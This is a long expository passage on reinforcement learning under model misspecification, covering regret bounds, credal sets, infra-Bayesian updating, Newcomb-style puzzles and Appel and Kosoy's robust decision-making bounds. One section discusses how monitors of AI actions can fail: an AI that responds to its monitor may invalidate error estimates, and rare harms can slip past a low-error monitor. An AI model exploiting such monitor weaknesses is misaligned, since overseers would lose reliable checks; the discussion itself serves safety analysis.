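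For smaller errors, Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*, proved a positive result. Their measure of misfit, $\mathcal I$, concerns planning backwards. Take any value function in the class for tomorrow and work out exactly what it implies for today. $\mathcal I$ is the largest error in the class's best approximation of the result. With $d$ features at each of $H$ steps and values between -1 and 1, regret after $K$ episodes is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

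$$H d\sqrt{K}\;+\;H\sqrt{d}\,\mathcal I\,K .$$

The first term is the reward the agent ordinarily loses while learning. The second grows in proportion to time, so the agent may never stop losing reward. With ten steps, 100 features and an error of 0.001, the second term allows a loss of 0.1 per episode forever, a hundred times the original error. With an error of 0.01, the bound permits any possible loss. Zanette and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case, though they expect better results on easier problems. Their algorithm has no known efficient implementation and requires the size of the error as an input.

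Recent bounds have the same form. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) covers agents that are penalized for straying from a reference policy. Misspecification adds regret proportional to $H^3\zeta^2$ per episode, where $\zeta$ is the class's error. Squaring a small error makes it much smaller, but the total still grows linearly with time, and the regret includes the penalty as well as the reward. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), current theory handles data limitations and misspecification separately. Some algorithms work with limited data and gaps in its coverage if the class is exactly right, and others work with a wrong class if the data cover the relevant situations well.

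Errors also accumulate in systems that learn by imitation, including language models trained to predict the next word. A system with a 1% chance of a mistake at each step has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without one, and after a mistake it may face situations its training never covered. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) examines how far such a learner falls short of the best model in a misspecified class. For any training objective like next-token prediction, the learner's error can exceed the best model's by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the length of the output. Other methods could in principle keep this factor constant, so the limit comes from the usual way of training rather than from the information in the data.

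### Competing with the best policy in hindsight

Hedge allows an opponent to choose the losses. Could an agent have an equally general guarantee when its actions have lasting effects? Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, considered repeated games of $H$ moves against an opponent whose moves the agent can't see. They proved that after $K$ games, any algorithm's regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight can be at least of order

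$$\min\{\sqrt{2^H K},\;K\}.$$

In their construction, the agent has to make $H$ correct choices, and the opponent scrambles the agent's observations so that it learns only at the end whether all of them were right. This resembles guessing the terminal's password, but the game has at most two states at each move. With 40 moves, regret grows linearly for roughly the first trillion games. Unlimited computing power would not help, because the agent lacks information.

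The benchmark can also be unreasonable. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) describes a game in which the opponent plays $H$ random bits and the agent wins if it matches the last one. No agent can expect to win more than half the time. But a policy chosen after the games are over can use the earlier bits to identify each game and play the bit that ended it. Even an agent that plays as well as possible can therefore have a regret of at least a quarter of the number of games played, for up to $2^{H-2}$ games.

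These lower bounds apply to every algorithm, so a theory for agents outside their hypothesis class has to restrict the environment, give the agent extra help or choose a less demanding benchmark. Tian and colleagues chose a less demanding benchmark, the most that the agent could secure against the worst possible opponent, and found an efficient algorithm whose regret grows only like $K^{2/3}$. Infra-Bayesianism uses the same kind of benchmark.

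### Poor benchmarks and rare disasters

Agnostic theory is most useful to alignment researchers when they need a classifier, such as a monitor that labels an AI's actions as harmful or harmless. The best monitor in the class may be poor, but the same mathematics that bounds the excess error also lets researchers estimate each monitor's actual error rate. With 1,000 monitors and 10,000 examples, they can be 95% confident that every estimate is within 0.023 of the true rate. They can therefore find out that the class is bad without knowing what a perfect monitor looks like. This depends on the AI continuing to behave as it did when they collected the examples, and an AI that learns or responds to the monitor may not.

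A monitor can have a very low error rate and still miss every harmful action. If fewer than one action in a thousand is harmful, a monitor that labels every action harmless has an error rate below 0.001. Designers can weight missed harms more heavily, but then the guarantee takes much longer to become informative.

The insured ship shows how much longer this can take. Insuring every voyage lost an average of 4 per voyage. Hedge would eventually learn to decline, but its bound assumes losses between 0 and 1. Since a single sinking costs 5,000, the bound in money is 5,000 times as large. With two options, "always insure" and "always decline", the bound falls below the total lost by always insuring only after about 540,000 voyages and 540 sinkings. If sinkings were a thousand times rarer and a thousand times as costly, it would take about 540 billion voyages. The agent might switch sooner, but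 the bound doesn't guarantee it. Hedge also assumes that there is always a next round, so its bound doesn't cover a disaster that leaves nobody able to learn from it.

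## Hypotheses that are sets of distributions

Tian and colleagues obtained a guarantee against an unpredictable opponent by comparing their agent's reward with the most it could secure in the worst case. In infra-Bayesianism, each hypothesis is a set of distributions, and the agent evaluates its options by the worst distribution in the set. Such a hypothesis can leave parts of the world undescribed, so it can be true of a world far too complex for the agent to model.

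### Leaving the dog out of the model

In the house with the dog, all three of the robot's models were false. Suppose the designers replace them with a single hypothesis: whichever passage the robot did not use yesterday is clear with probability at least 0.9. This hypothesis doesn't include a dog, and it leaves the probability that the other passage is clear unspecified. Many environments satisfy it, including the house with the dog. If the robot repeats yesterday's route, the worst of these environments blocks it every time. If it alternates, it has at least a 90% chance of getting through in all of them. A robot that plans for the worst case therefore alternates, and in the real house it delivers every basket, although the hypothesis guarantees only a 90% chance of getting through each time.

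A designer who had thought of the dog could have added an exact model of it. But the looser hypothesis also covers houses that nobody could model exactly, such as one where a toddler sometimes leaves toys where she last saw the robot.

On AXRP, Kosoy gave the example of an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit is 0 and the others may follow no computable pattern. Filan asked why an agent could not average over all the possibilities for the other bits. Kosoy answered that any average also makes definite predictions about those bits. Since the agent has to be able to compute the average, it is in effect assuming that the whole sequence is simple. She said Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

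P1 does not rule out this kind of hypothesis, because the true environment only has to be in the set. Choosing the set is difficult. The set of all environments contains the true one but gives no guarantees. A narrower set gives stronger guarantees but is more likely to exclude the true environment. Kosoy hopes that an agent with many such sets will have at least one that contains the true environment and is narrow enough to be useful.

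### Credal sets and the maximin rule

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can quantify, from what is now called Knightian uncertainty, which they cannot. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn of 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. An observer who learns only that at most 25 of the balls are red can represent what she knows by the set of all distributions that give red a probability between 0 and 0.25.

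This is a *credal set*, a closed convex set of probability distributions used as a single belief. "Closed" means the set includes its limits, here 0 and 0.25, so it always has a worst member. "Convex" means any mixture of two members is also a member. Adding the mixtures never changes the worst case, because the expected value under a mixture lies between the expected values under its parts.

The worst-case expectation of a quantity $f$ under the credal set $C$ is

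$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_C(f)=\min_{\mu\in C}\ \mathbb{E}_\mu(f).$$

A ticket that pays 1 if the next ball is red has a worst-case expectation of 0, and a ticket that pays 1 if it is black has a worst-case expectation of 0.75. With a single distribution, the two expectations would add up to 1, and the missing 0.25 reflects what the observer doesn't know. Half of each ticket pays 0.5 whatever happens, which is more than 0.375, the average of the two worst cases. Hedging therefore has a value that it lacks for someone who maximizes expected payout under one distribution.

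These ideas are older than infra-Bayesianism. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler listed conditions on a person's preferences, including a liking for hedges. They proved that anyone who meets the conditions chooses as if she had a closed convex set of distributions and ranked her options by worst-case expected utility. Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) developed a general theory in which the worst-case expectation of a gamble is roughly the highest price a person is willing to pay for it. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) applies credal sets to learning from data whose source changes between training and use. It infers a credal set from several training sets and derives error bounds both with and without realizability.

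Kosoy told Filan that she had only a vague idea of this literature when she started. She thinks the main novelty of her work with Appel is connecting that literature to reinforcement learning.

For an agent that acts, let $U$ be its total reward. The *maximin rule* selects the policy $\pi$ with the highest worst-case expectation of $U$. An agent usually has several hypotheses $C_1, C_2, \dots$ with prior weights $w_1, w_2, \dots$, and it then chooses the policy that achieves

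$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_i w_i\,\min_{\mu\in C_i}\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}(U).$$

So the agent averages over its hypotheses as a Bayesian does, and assumes the worst only about what each one leaves open. This pessimism has critics, but it gives every hypothesis a clear meaning, because if the true environment is in $C_i$, a policy earns at least its worst-case value under $C_i$.

### A bet against a predictor

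Gelb uses a bet to show what sets of distributions add. Two yes-or-no questions have four possible pairs of answers, all equally likely. Omega, a predictor, chooses which question to ask, and the player can bet on yes, bet on no or decline. A correct bet wins 1.1 and a wrong one loses 1. Omega knows both answers and can predict how the player would bet on each question.

Bob is a Bayesian. He has a single joint distribution over the two answers and Omega's choice of question, and he assumes that his bet can't influence any of them. Once he hears the question, at least one of the two possible answers has a probability of 1/2 or more. The expected value of betting on that answer is at least

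$$\tfrac12\times 1.1-\tfrac12\times 1=0.05,$$

so Bob bets. This is true of any distribution he might have. If he suspects that Omega prefers questions whose answer is no, for instance, he bets on no and expects to win even more.

Omega asks Bob a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob's bets would be right on both questions with probability 1/4, and those are the only occasions on which he wins. His real expected payoff is therefore

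$$\tfrac14\times 1.1-\tfrac34\times 1=-0.475 .$$

In 1,000 rounds, if he never changes his mind, he expects to win at least 50 and actually loses about 475.

Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian, and her hypothesis is the credal set of all the distributions Bob might have had. If she plans to bet yes on both questions, her set contains a distribution in which Omega always asks a question whose answer is no if there is one, and under that distribution she loses 0.475 on average. Any other plan that bets on both questions also loses 0.475 on average under some distribution in the set. If she bets on only one question, Omega can ask it just when she would be wrong, and she loses 0.5 on average. If she always declines, she gets 0 under every distribution in the set, so she declines. She couldn't have reached this decision by averaging the members of her set, because the average is a single distribution,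 and betting looks profitable under any one distribution.

The example depends on Omega being able to predict Ingrid completely. If she could toss a fair coin that Omega can't foresee and bet accordingly, she would be right half the time under every distribution in her set. The worst-case value of betting would then be 0.05, so she would bet. Diffractor and Vanessa exclude this by considering only deterministic policies. An agent that wants a random number has to get it from a device in its environment, and the device may be biased or insecure. This restriction is reasonable for an agent that is part of the physical world, but it means Ingrid's refusal is right only if she has no coin she can trust.

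Bob can stop losing by modelling Omega if he gives up the assumption that his bet is irrelevant to the outcome. Suppose his prior includes the hypothesis that any bet he makes wins with probability 1/4. After a few dozen rounds this hypothesis will usually have strong support, and Bob will stop betting. So the example doesn't show that every Bayesian goes on losing forever. But Bob now has the strange belief that the answer to the question is yes with probability 1/4 if he bets on yes and with probability 3/4 if he bets on no, as though his bet changed the facts.

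That hypothesis works because Omega treats Bob the same way in every round. If Omega's success varied with the question or with Bob's earlier bets, Bob would need to know when Omega was going to predict him correctly. Bob cannot build an exact model of Omega because of the regress between agents that model each other. Ingrid can decline without any model of Omega.

Her approach has a drawback too. If the person asking is a child who picks questions at random, Ingrid gives up an expected profit of 0.05 per round. She can reduce this loss by adding a hypothesis in which the choice of question is unrelated to the answers. With prior weight $w$ on that hypothesis, and only one round to play, her expected profit from betting is $0.05\,w-0.475\,(1-w)$, so she bets if $w$ is above about 0.905.

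### Why the agent has to remember what it did not see

A Bayesian acts the same whether it makes a complete plan at the start or decides as it goes along, updating its beliefs with Bayes' rule. With credal sets, the obvious way to update is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution separately. Diffractor and Vanessa use a guessing game to show that this fails, and a small change to the game's rewards makes the failure more pronounced.

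An agent sees how a fair coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty between two environments, Copy and Reverse, which give the following rewards.

| | Coin lands heads, agent says "heads" | Coin lands heads, agent says "tails" | Coin lands tails, agent says "tails" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reverse | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |

When the coin lands tails, saying "heads" earns 0 in Copy and 0.5 in Reverse, so the agent never does better by saying it. That leaves two plans to compare before the toss.

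| Plan | Expected reward in Copy | Expected reward in Reverse | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent plans to say "tails" every time. The coin lands heads. Both environments gave heads a probability of 1/2, so both remain in the set after each is updated separately. Saying "heads" earns 1 in Copy or 0.1 in Reverse, with a worst case of 0.1. Saying "tails" earns 0 or 1, with a worst case of 0. The agent therefore switches to "heads", although its plan already accounted for this outcome. By its original standard, its policy is now worth 0.3 instead of 0.5.

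The agent goes wrong because it ignores what it would have earned if the coin had landed the other way. In Copy, its plan was certain to earn 1 if the coin landed tails, so earning nothing on heads was acceptable. After the separate updates, Copy looks like an environment in which saying "tails" simply earns nothing.

Kosoy and Appel solve this with a more general object than a probability distribution, called an *a-measure*, which is a pair $(m,b)$. The measure $m$ is like a probability distribution, except that its total need not be 1, and $b$ is a nonnegative constant. The pair gives a reward $f$ the value $m(f)+b$, where $m(f)$ is the sum of the rewards weighted by $m$. When the agent observes something, it removes from $m$ everything the observation rules out, and adds to $b$ the reward it would have expected from the part it removed. In the coin game, this gives the following values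 after the coin lands heads.

| | Weight left in $m$ | Constant $b$ | Value of saying "heads" | Value of saying "tails" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Reverse | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.3 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 |
| Worst case | | | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The worst cases are the same as those of the two original plans, so the agent keeps to its plan and says "tails". Finally, the agent rescales the numbers, which doesn't change any choice. It subtracts 0.25 from both constants and then doubles everything, so each measure totals 1 again. Copy is left with a constant of 0.5 and Reverse with 0. This is the result of the separate updates, plus a credit of 0.5 in Copy for what the agent would have earned there if the coin had landed tails.

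Both the measure and the constant are necessary. Suppose one distribution in the set gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01. Updating each distribution separately would treat the two equally, although the evidence favours the first by fifty to one. Measures with totals of 0.5 and 0.01 preserve that information, but using them without the constants would be even worse than updating separately. With rewards between 0 and 1, nothing could be worth more than 0.01 under the second measure, so the minimum would usually fall on the distribution that the evidence counts against. The constant corrects this by adding the expected reward from the outcomes that did not occur, which had a probability of 99% under the second distribution.

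If the set contains only one distribution, the constant adds the same amount to every option and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. Otherwise, as Kosoy told Filan, the update also depends on the agent's utility function and on what the agent would have done if it had seen something else. *elementary infra bayesianism* represents this dependence with a function $g$, which it describes as how much the agent cares about what happens in the regions that the evidence has made very unlikely or impossible. In the coin game, an agent that sets $g$ to zero goes back to saying "heads". A Bayesian can work out what is true before deciding what it wants, but an infra-Bayesian can't if it wants its later choices to agree with its original plan.

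Kosoy notes that an agent can use plain credal sets if it chooses its whole policy in advance and then follows it, but a long-lived agent would have to prepare for an astronomical number of possible histories. People often change their plans for no good reason, and some of Kosoy's readers have asked whether a realistic agent needs to keep to its original plan. The case for consistency is strong when the goal is a provable guarantee. A regret bound applies to the agent's whole policy, evaluated under its prior, so an agent that departs from its best plan may lose the guarantee.

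An *infradistribution* is, roughly, a closed convex set of a-measures, scaled so that a constant reward of 0 has value 0 and a constant reward of 1 has value 1. According to nLab's *infra-Bayesianism*, infradistributions generalize credal sets, which in turn generalize probability distributions. Kosoy prefers an equivalent definition without the sets. A probability distribution assigns an expected value to every reward function linearly, so the value of an average of reward functions is the average of their values. For an infradistribution, the value of the average can be higher than the average of the values, as it was for the two half-tickets. Apart from some technical conditions, the only other requirement is that a larger reward never has a lower value.

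This lets much of ordinary probability theory carry over. An agent with a prior over several infradistributions can update each of them and then adjust their weights, much as a Bayesian does. The new weight of a hypothesis depends on the gap, under that hypothesis, between the values of the best and worst rewards the agent could get from now on. If nothing the agent does can matter any more under some hypothesis, that hypothesis's weight falls to zero, and the agent attends to the others.

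A credal set is a claim about the world, which is true if the real distribution is in the set. The meaning of a set of a-measures is less clear, because its constants record what the agent wanted and planned. Kosoy interprets it as a guarantee of a minimum reward that varies with the true distribution. With a credal set, the guaranteed minimum is the same for all members, and there is no guarantee for any other distribution. This interpretation is clear enough for proving theorems, but it makes an infradistribution look more like a performance guarantee than a belief.

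### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, Omega lets the agent take either a large box alone or both the large box and a small one. The small box contains \$1,000. The large box contains \$1,000,000 if Omega predicted that the agent would take only that box, and is otherwise empty. Omega always predicts correctly, so agents that take one box leave with \$1,000,000 and agents that take both leave with \$1,000. But the large box is already full or empty when the agent chooses, so taking both gives the agent \$1,000 more than taking the large box alone, whatever it holds.

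An ordinary environment responds to the agent's actions, but in Newcomb's problem the contents of the large box depend on the agent's policy before it has acted. Diffractor and Vanessa represent this with a set of ordinary environments, one for each policy that Omega might predict, so the large box is full in one and empty in the other. They then add the "Nirvana trick", a rule that gives the agent infinite reward if it ever contradicts the prediction.

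| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box, without the trick | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Take both, without the trick | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Take one box, with the trick | 1,000,000 | infinite | 1,000,000 |
| Take both, with the trick | infinite | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Without the trick, an agent following the maximin rule takes both boxes. The trick assigns infinite reward to wrong predictions, so they can never be the worst case, and the agent compares a million with a thousand and takes one box. The infinite reward doesn't conflict with anything the agent will observe, because Omega never makes a mistake. Kosoy admits that the trick was ad hoc when she introduced it. She and Appel later found a more natural version, in which a wrong prediction leads to an empty set of distributions. In the theory, an empty set represents a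 contradiction, and the minimum over it is infinite by convention.

The trick works together with the constants in the a-measures. In counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for \$100. If it lands tails, Omega pays \$1,000,000, but only to an agent that would have handed over the \$100. Once the coin has landed heads, an agent that considers only its present situation sees nothing to gain and refuses. For an infra-Bayesian, the environment in which Omega predicted payment includes a constant of \$500,000, which is the \$1,000,000 reward multiplied by the one-half probability of tails. Paying is worth 500,000 − 50, or \$499,950, in that environment, and infinitely much in the environment where Omega predicted refusal, because it contradicts the prediction. Refusing is worth nothing in that second environment, so the agent pays.

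Kosoy treats these puzzles as a special case of non-realizability. The agent needs only a hypothesis in which Omega may predict anything, together with the rule about contradictions, so it doesn't have to simulate Omega. According to Kosoy, an agent that plays the game repeatedly with such a hypothesis in its prior will converge to the payoff of the best policy against a predictor that is always right.

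This doesn't work for every problem with a predictor. Suppose the large box is transparent, and Omega fills it only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, would leave the small box behind. In the environment where Omega predicts that the agent would take both, the large box is empty, so the agent never gets the chance to prove Omega wrong. The worst case is therefore at most \$1,000 whatever the agent would have done with a full box, and the maximin rule no longer gives it a reason to leave the small box behind.

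Kosoy and Appel call the condition that fails here *pseudocausality*, which means roughly that what happens to the agent must not depend on what it would do in a situation that has probability zero. The difficulty disappears if there is a small chance that the large box is full regardless of the prediction, since a small chance of an infinite reward is enough to rule out the bad environment. The agent can produce the same effect by occasionally acting at random, as many learning algorithms already do to explore. Another solution uses infinitely small probabilities, but it makes the mathematics much more complicated. Kosoy finds both solutions a little hacky and suggests that pseudocausality might be a reasonable standard for which problems are fair to an agent.

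### Agents made of computations

Even in Newcomb's problem, the agent is formally outside the world and connected to it by actions and observations. Kosoy's *infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) removes this separation. A hypothesis now covers both the physical world and the outputs of computer programs, with Knightian uncertainty about what the agent can't work out. The agent derives from it which programs the physical world is running, and treats itself as one of them. Its goals concern which programs run and what they output, so it can care about people it will never observe, provided it regards them as computations. The main objection is to the *monotonicity principle*, which requires that running an additional program never makes the world worse. An agent that obeys it can want a happy simulated mind to exist, but it cannot prefer an idle computer to one that simulates a mind in agony.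 Most people would prefer the idle computer, so an AI that had to represent their values in this form would get an important part of them wrong.

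## Regret bounds for set-valued hypotheses, and how much they promise

The designers knew that the loose hypothesis about the two passages was true, so the robot only had to plan with it. An agent with many loose hypotheses also has to find out which are true, in a world that may behave differently every day. It can't rely on estimating frequencies, because there may be no stable frequencies to estimate.

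By 2023, Kosoy had shown that learning is still possible with set-valued hypotheses. According to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, every class of set-valued bandits is learnable, and so is every class of set-valued models with finitely many hidden states, provided the agent can always get from any state to any other no matter how the unmodelled part of the world behaves. These theorems show that average regret eventually goes to zero, but not how quickly.

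### A game against nature

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies an agent that acts for $T$ rounds. In each round it takes an action $a$, observes an outcome $o$ and receives a reward $r(a,o)$ between 0 and 1. A model $M$ assigns each action a credal set $M(a)$ of distributions over outcomes. "Nature", the game-theory term for whatever produces the outcomes, can pick any distribution in that set, and its pick can depend on everything in earlier rounds. An environment $\theta$ is *consistent* with $M$ if, after every possible history, its outcome distribution for each action $a$ lies in $M(a)$. $M$ is then a true model of $\theta$, and an environment can have several true models.

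The worst-case reward of an action under a model is

$$f^M(a)=\min_{\mu\in M(a)}\ \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mu}\,[r(a,o)],$$

and the model's maximin value is the highest worst-case reward of any action. The regret of a policy $\pi$ compares this value with what the agent earns in the least favourable consistent environment:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,M,T)=\max_{\theta\ \text{consistent with}\ M}\Big(T\cdot\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a_t,o_t)\Big]\Big).$$

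Suppose a model specifies only that the hall is clear with probability at least 0.7 every morning. Its maximin value is 0.7, so the benchmark for 1,000 trips is 700 baskets, even if the hall is actually clear 80% of the time and a robot that always used it would deliver 800. Regret against this weaker benchmark is not subject to the exponential lower bound on regret against the best policy in hindsight.

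A round can also be a whole episode, where the action is a policy for the episode and the outcome is everything that happens in it. In the house with the dog, one round could be a week of laundry, with two states that record which passage the robot used last. The dog can carry its habits from one week to the next because nature has memory.

Engineers already use similar models, called robust Markov decision processes, for robots that train in a simulator and then work in the physical world. Most of that research assumes that each set is a ball around the simulator's distribution and the agent learns from the simulator. This works only if the simulator is accurate enough. Appel and Kosoy's agent learns from the world, and its sets can be any closed convex sets. They suggest a household robot that uses ordinary probabilities to describe its movements and the objects it handles, and uses sets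 to describe the people around it.

### Earning reward while telling models apart

Exploring loses an agent reward, but if it always takes the action it currently thinks best, it may never discover a better one. The *decision-estimation coefficient*, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021 for ordinary models, measures how hard this tradeoff is for a given class of models. Roughly, it is the reward per round that an agent may have to give up because its actions can't distinguish some models from its current forecast.

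Appel and Kosoy had to change the measure of similarity. Suppose a model says that the kitchen is clear at least 90% of the time, and the agent's forecast is 95%. The forecast is one that the model allows, so the distance from the forecast to the model should be zero. They therefore use the distance $D$ from the forecast to the nearest distribution in the model's set. (The underlying measure is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no outcome in common.)

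Write $\widehat M$ for the agent's forecast, $p$ for its action probabilities and $\mu$ for a set of weights on the models in the class $\mathcal H$, adding up to at most 1. Their version of the coefficient is

$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H,\widehat M)=\min_{p}\ \max_{\mu}\ \mathbb{E}_{M\sim\mu,\,a\sim p}\Big[\max_{a'}f^M(a')-f^{\widehat M}(a)\Big],$$

where the maximum covers only weights that satisfy

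$$\mathbb{E}_{M\sim\mu,\,a\sim p}\big[D^2(\widehat M(a)\to M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2 .$$

The first line is the gap between the reward the models guarantee and the reward the agent expects. The second line allows only models that the agent's actions would barely distinguish from its forecast. A model whose squared distance is twice the limit still counts, but at only half its weight. The coefficient of the whole class, $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)$, is the largest value over all forecasts.

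Suppose the robot forecasts that the hall is clear with probability 0.7 and the kitchen with probability 0.5. Its class contains two models. The first matches the forecast exactly, and under the second the hall is clear with probability at least 0.7 and the kitchen with probability at least 0.9. A robot that always takes the hall never learns which model is true, and if the second is true, it falls short by 0.2 per trip. If it takes the kitchen with probability $q$, it expects to lose $0.2\,q$ per trip under its forecast, but it gathers evidence about which model is true. The squared distance between a 0.5 and a 0.9 chance is about 0.106, so by the formula the best compromise is $q\approx 3.1\,\varepsilon$, and the coefficient for this forecast is about $1.2\,\varepsilon$.

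The algorithm, Estimations to Decisions, repeats four steps.

1. A separate estimator produces a forecast for every action.
2. The agent finds the action probabilities that minimize the coefficient for the models it has not yet discarded.
3. It draws an action from those probabilities and observes the outcome.
4. It adds up each model's expected squared distance from all the forecasts so far, and discards the model while the total exceeds a threshold $\beta$.

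The algorithm sets $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}$, so an agent with a longer time horizon explores less often. With two models, 10,000 trips and a 1% allowed chance of failure, $\beta$ is about 6, and the robot tries the kitchen on about 7.5% of mornings. If the forecast doesn't change, the robot discards the second model after about 750 trips, of which about 57 go through the kitchen. It loses about 11 baskets on those trips.

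### A prediction market for forecasts

Averaging past outcomes can give a poor forecast here, because the pattern of outcomes may change whenever the average has caught up. Appel and Kosoy use an imaginary prediction market. Every model in the class has a bettor, and the market's odds are the forecast. At each step the algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor whose model is true tends to profit whenever the odds stray outside what that model allows. No bettor can hold more than all the money in the market, so the odds can't stray too far for too long.

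For a finite class, this argument limits the total squared distance between the forecasts and any true model to

$$\beta=\ln\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta},$$

where $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of models and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. With $\delta=0.01$, the limit is about 12 for a thousand models and 19 for a million. An ordinary Bayesian learner has nearly the same bound, so replacing single distributions with sets hardly affects how much data the forecasts need.

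The sets create a new kind of error. Suppose a true model guarantees at least 0.7 from some action, the action always pays 0.8, and the forecast is always 0.9. The forecast is always consistent with the model but always too high. In ordinary learning, a forecast that stays close to the true model can't have this problem. Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor that profits whenever the market overestimates the reward. This bettor also can't win more than all the money, so the total overestimate $\alpha$ grows only like $\sqrt T$.

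With these limits, the regret against any model in the class is at most

$$2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)+\alpha+2T\delta .$$

If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, as it did for the robot's forecast, the first term grows like $\sqrt T$ for a finite class. For classes whose coefficient shrinks more slowly, the known upper and lower bounds are far apart.

| Coefficient shrinks like | Upper bound on regret grows like | Lower bound on regret grows like |
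|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | $T^{1/2}$ | does not apply |
| $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
| $\varepsilon^{1/3}$ | $T^{5/6}$ | $T^{3/4}$ |

In the middle row, after a million rounds, the best achievable regret could be of order 1,000 or of order 32,000. The table ignores logarithms and the difficulty of making the forecasts. The corresponding bounds for ordinary models are much closer together. The bounds for set-valued hypotheses still determine which classes an agent can learn, if learning means that regret grows no faster than some power of $T$ below 1. No algorithm can achieve this if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$. Estimations to Decisions achieves it if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power and accurate forecasting is possible.

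### Two cases with explicit bounds

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, had already proved regret bounds for models made of linear equations about outcome probabilities. Such a model might have a single equation, under which a red light and a green light are equally likely after the agent presses a certain button, without specifying how often either appears. The agent knows the general form of the equations but has to learn their coefficients.

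Her algorithm adapts UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard method for ordinary bandits. UCB estimates each action's value as the highest still plausible on the evidence, then takes the action with the highest estimate. If the estimate was right, the agent has chosen well, and if it was too high, the result lowers it, which can't happen very often. An infra-Bayesian agent that works this way is optimistic about which model is true but pessimistic about whatever each model leaves open.

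Kosoy's upper bound on regret over $T$ rounds grows like $Z^2\sqrt{WT}$, where $Z$ is the dimension of the space of models and $W$ is the number of equations. Appel and Kosoy reduce $Z^2$ to $Z$, which makes the bound about 20 times smaller when $Z = 20$. Its dependence on dimension now matches that of ordinary linear bandits. Neither bound depends on the number of actions or possible observations. Both include two other factors, which describe the geometry of the models and can be large. One of them grows without limit as the angle between a model's set and the edge of the space of all distributions goes to zero.

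The second case covers episodes of $H$ steps with $S$ states and $A$ actions, where the state and action together determine a set of distributions over the next state and reward. Tian and colleagues had studied this as a game against an opponent whose moves the agent can't see.

| | Regret after $T$ episodes | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | $H^2\,(SAT^2)^{1/3}$ | Efficient |
| Appel and Kosoy | $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$ | Not efficient |

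Ignoring constants and logarithms, and with rewards on the same scale, the new bound is lower than the older one only once $T$ exceeds $S^7A$. That is 256 episodes for two states and two actions, and 40 million for ten states and four actions. The bounds as written give a lower threshold, $S^7A/H^6$, because Tian and colleagues allow the total reward in an episode to be as high as $H$, while Appel and Kosoy essentially limit it to 1. This difference accounts for one factor of $H$ in the older bound.

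The new bound also takes a long time to become informative. In the house with the dog, with seven-day episodes and the same simplifications, it rules nothing out for the first 784 weeks, or about 15 years. The robot would probably learn to alternate much sooner, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

No one yet knows whether an efficient algorithm can achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$ with a reasonable dependence on $H$, $S$ and $A$. Such an algorithm exists for players who can see their opponent's moves, but Appel and Kosoy consider this assumption unnatural for their purposes, since the "opponent" is everything about the world that the agent has failed to model. The gap also matters for P1. Kosoy argued against exact models because computing power is limited, but so far the best guarantee for their replacements depends on an algorithm that may need too much computing power.

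### Some model still has to be true

All these bounds assume that at least one model in the class is consistent with the real environment. Appel and Kosoy describe their realizability assumption as "much weaker and more realistic" than the usual one. But if no model in the class is consistent with the environment, the theorem guarantees nothing, as in the ordinary theory.

Designers can make a model more likely to be true by making it vaguer. If every set in model $M$ lies inside the corresponding set in model $M'$, every environment consistent with $M$ is also consistent with $M'$. But a minimum can't rise when the set grows, so the guaranteed reward under $M'$ can't be higher than under $M$.

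In one example, guests stay at a house in alternate months. The hall is clear with probability 0.95 on mornings without guests and 0.75 on mornings with them. The robot doesn't know about the guests, and its models don't describe the kitchen.

| Claim about the hall on every morning | True of this house? | Guaranteed baskets per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Clear with probability exactly 0.9 | No | 0.9 |
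| Clear with probability at least 0.85 | No | 0.85 |
| Clear with probability at least 0.7 | Yes | 0.7 |
| Clear with probability at least 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 |
| Anything can happen | Yes | 0 |

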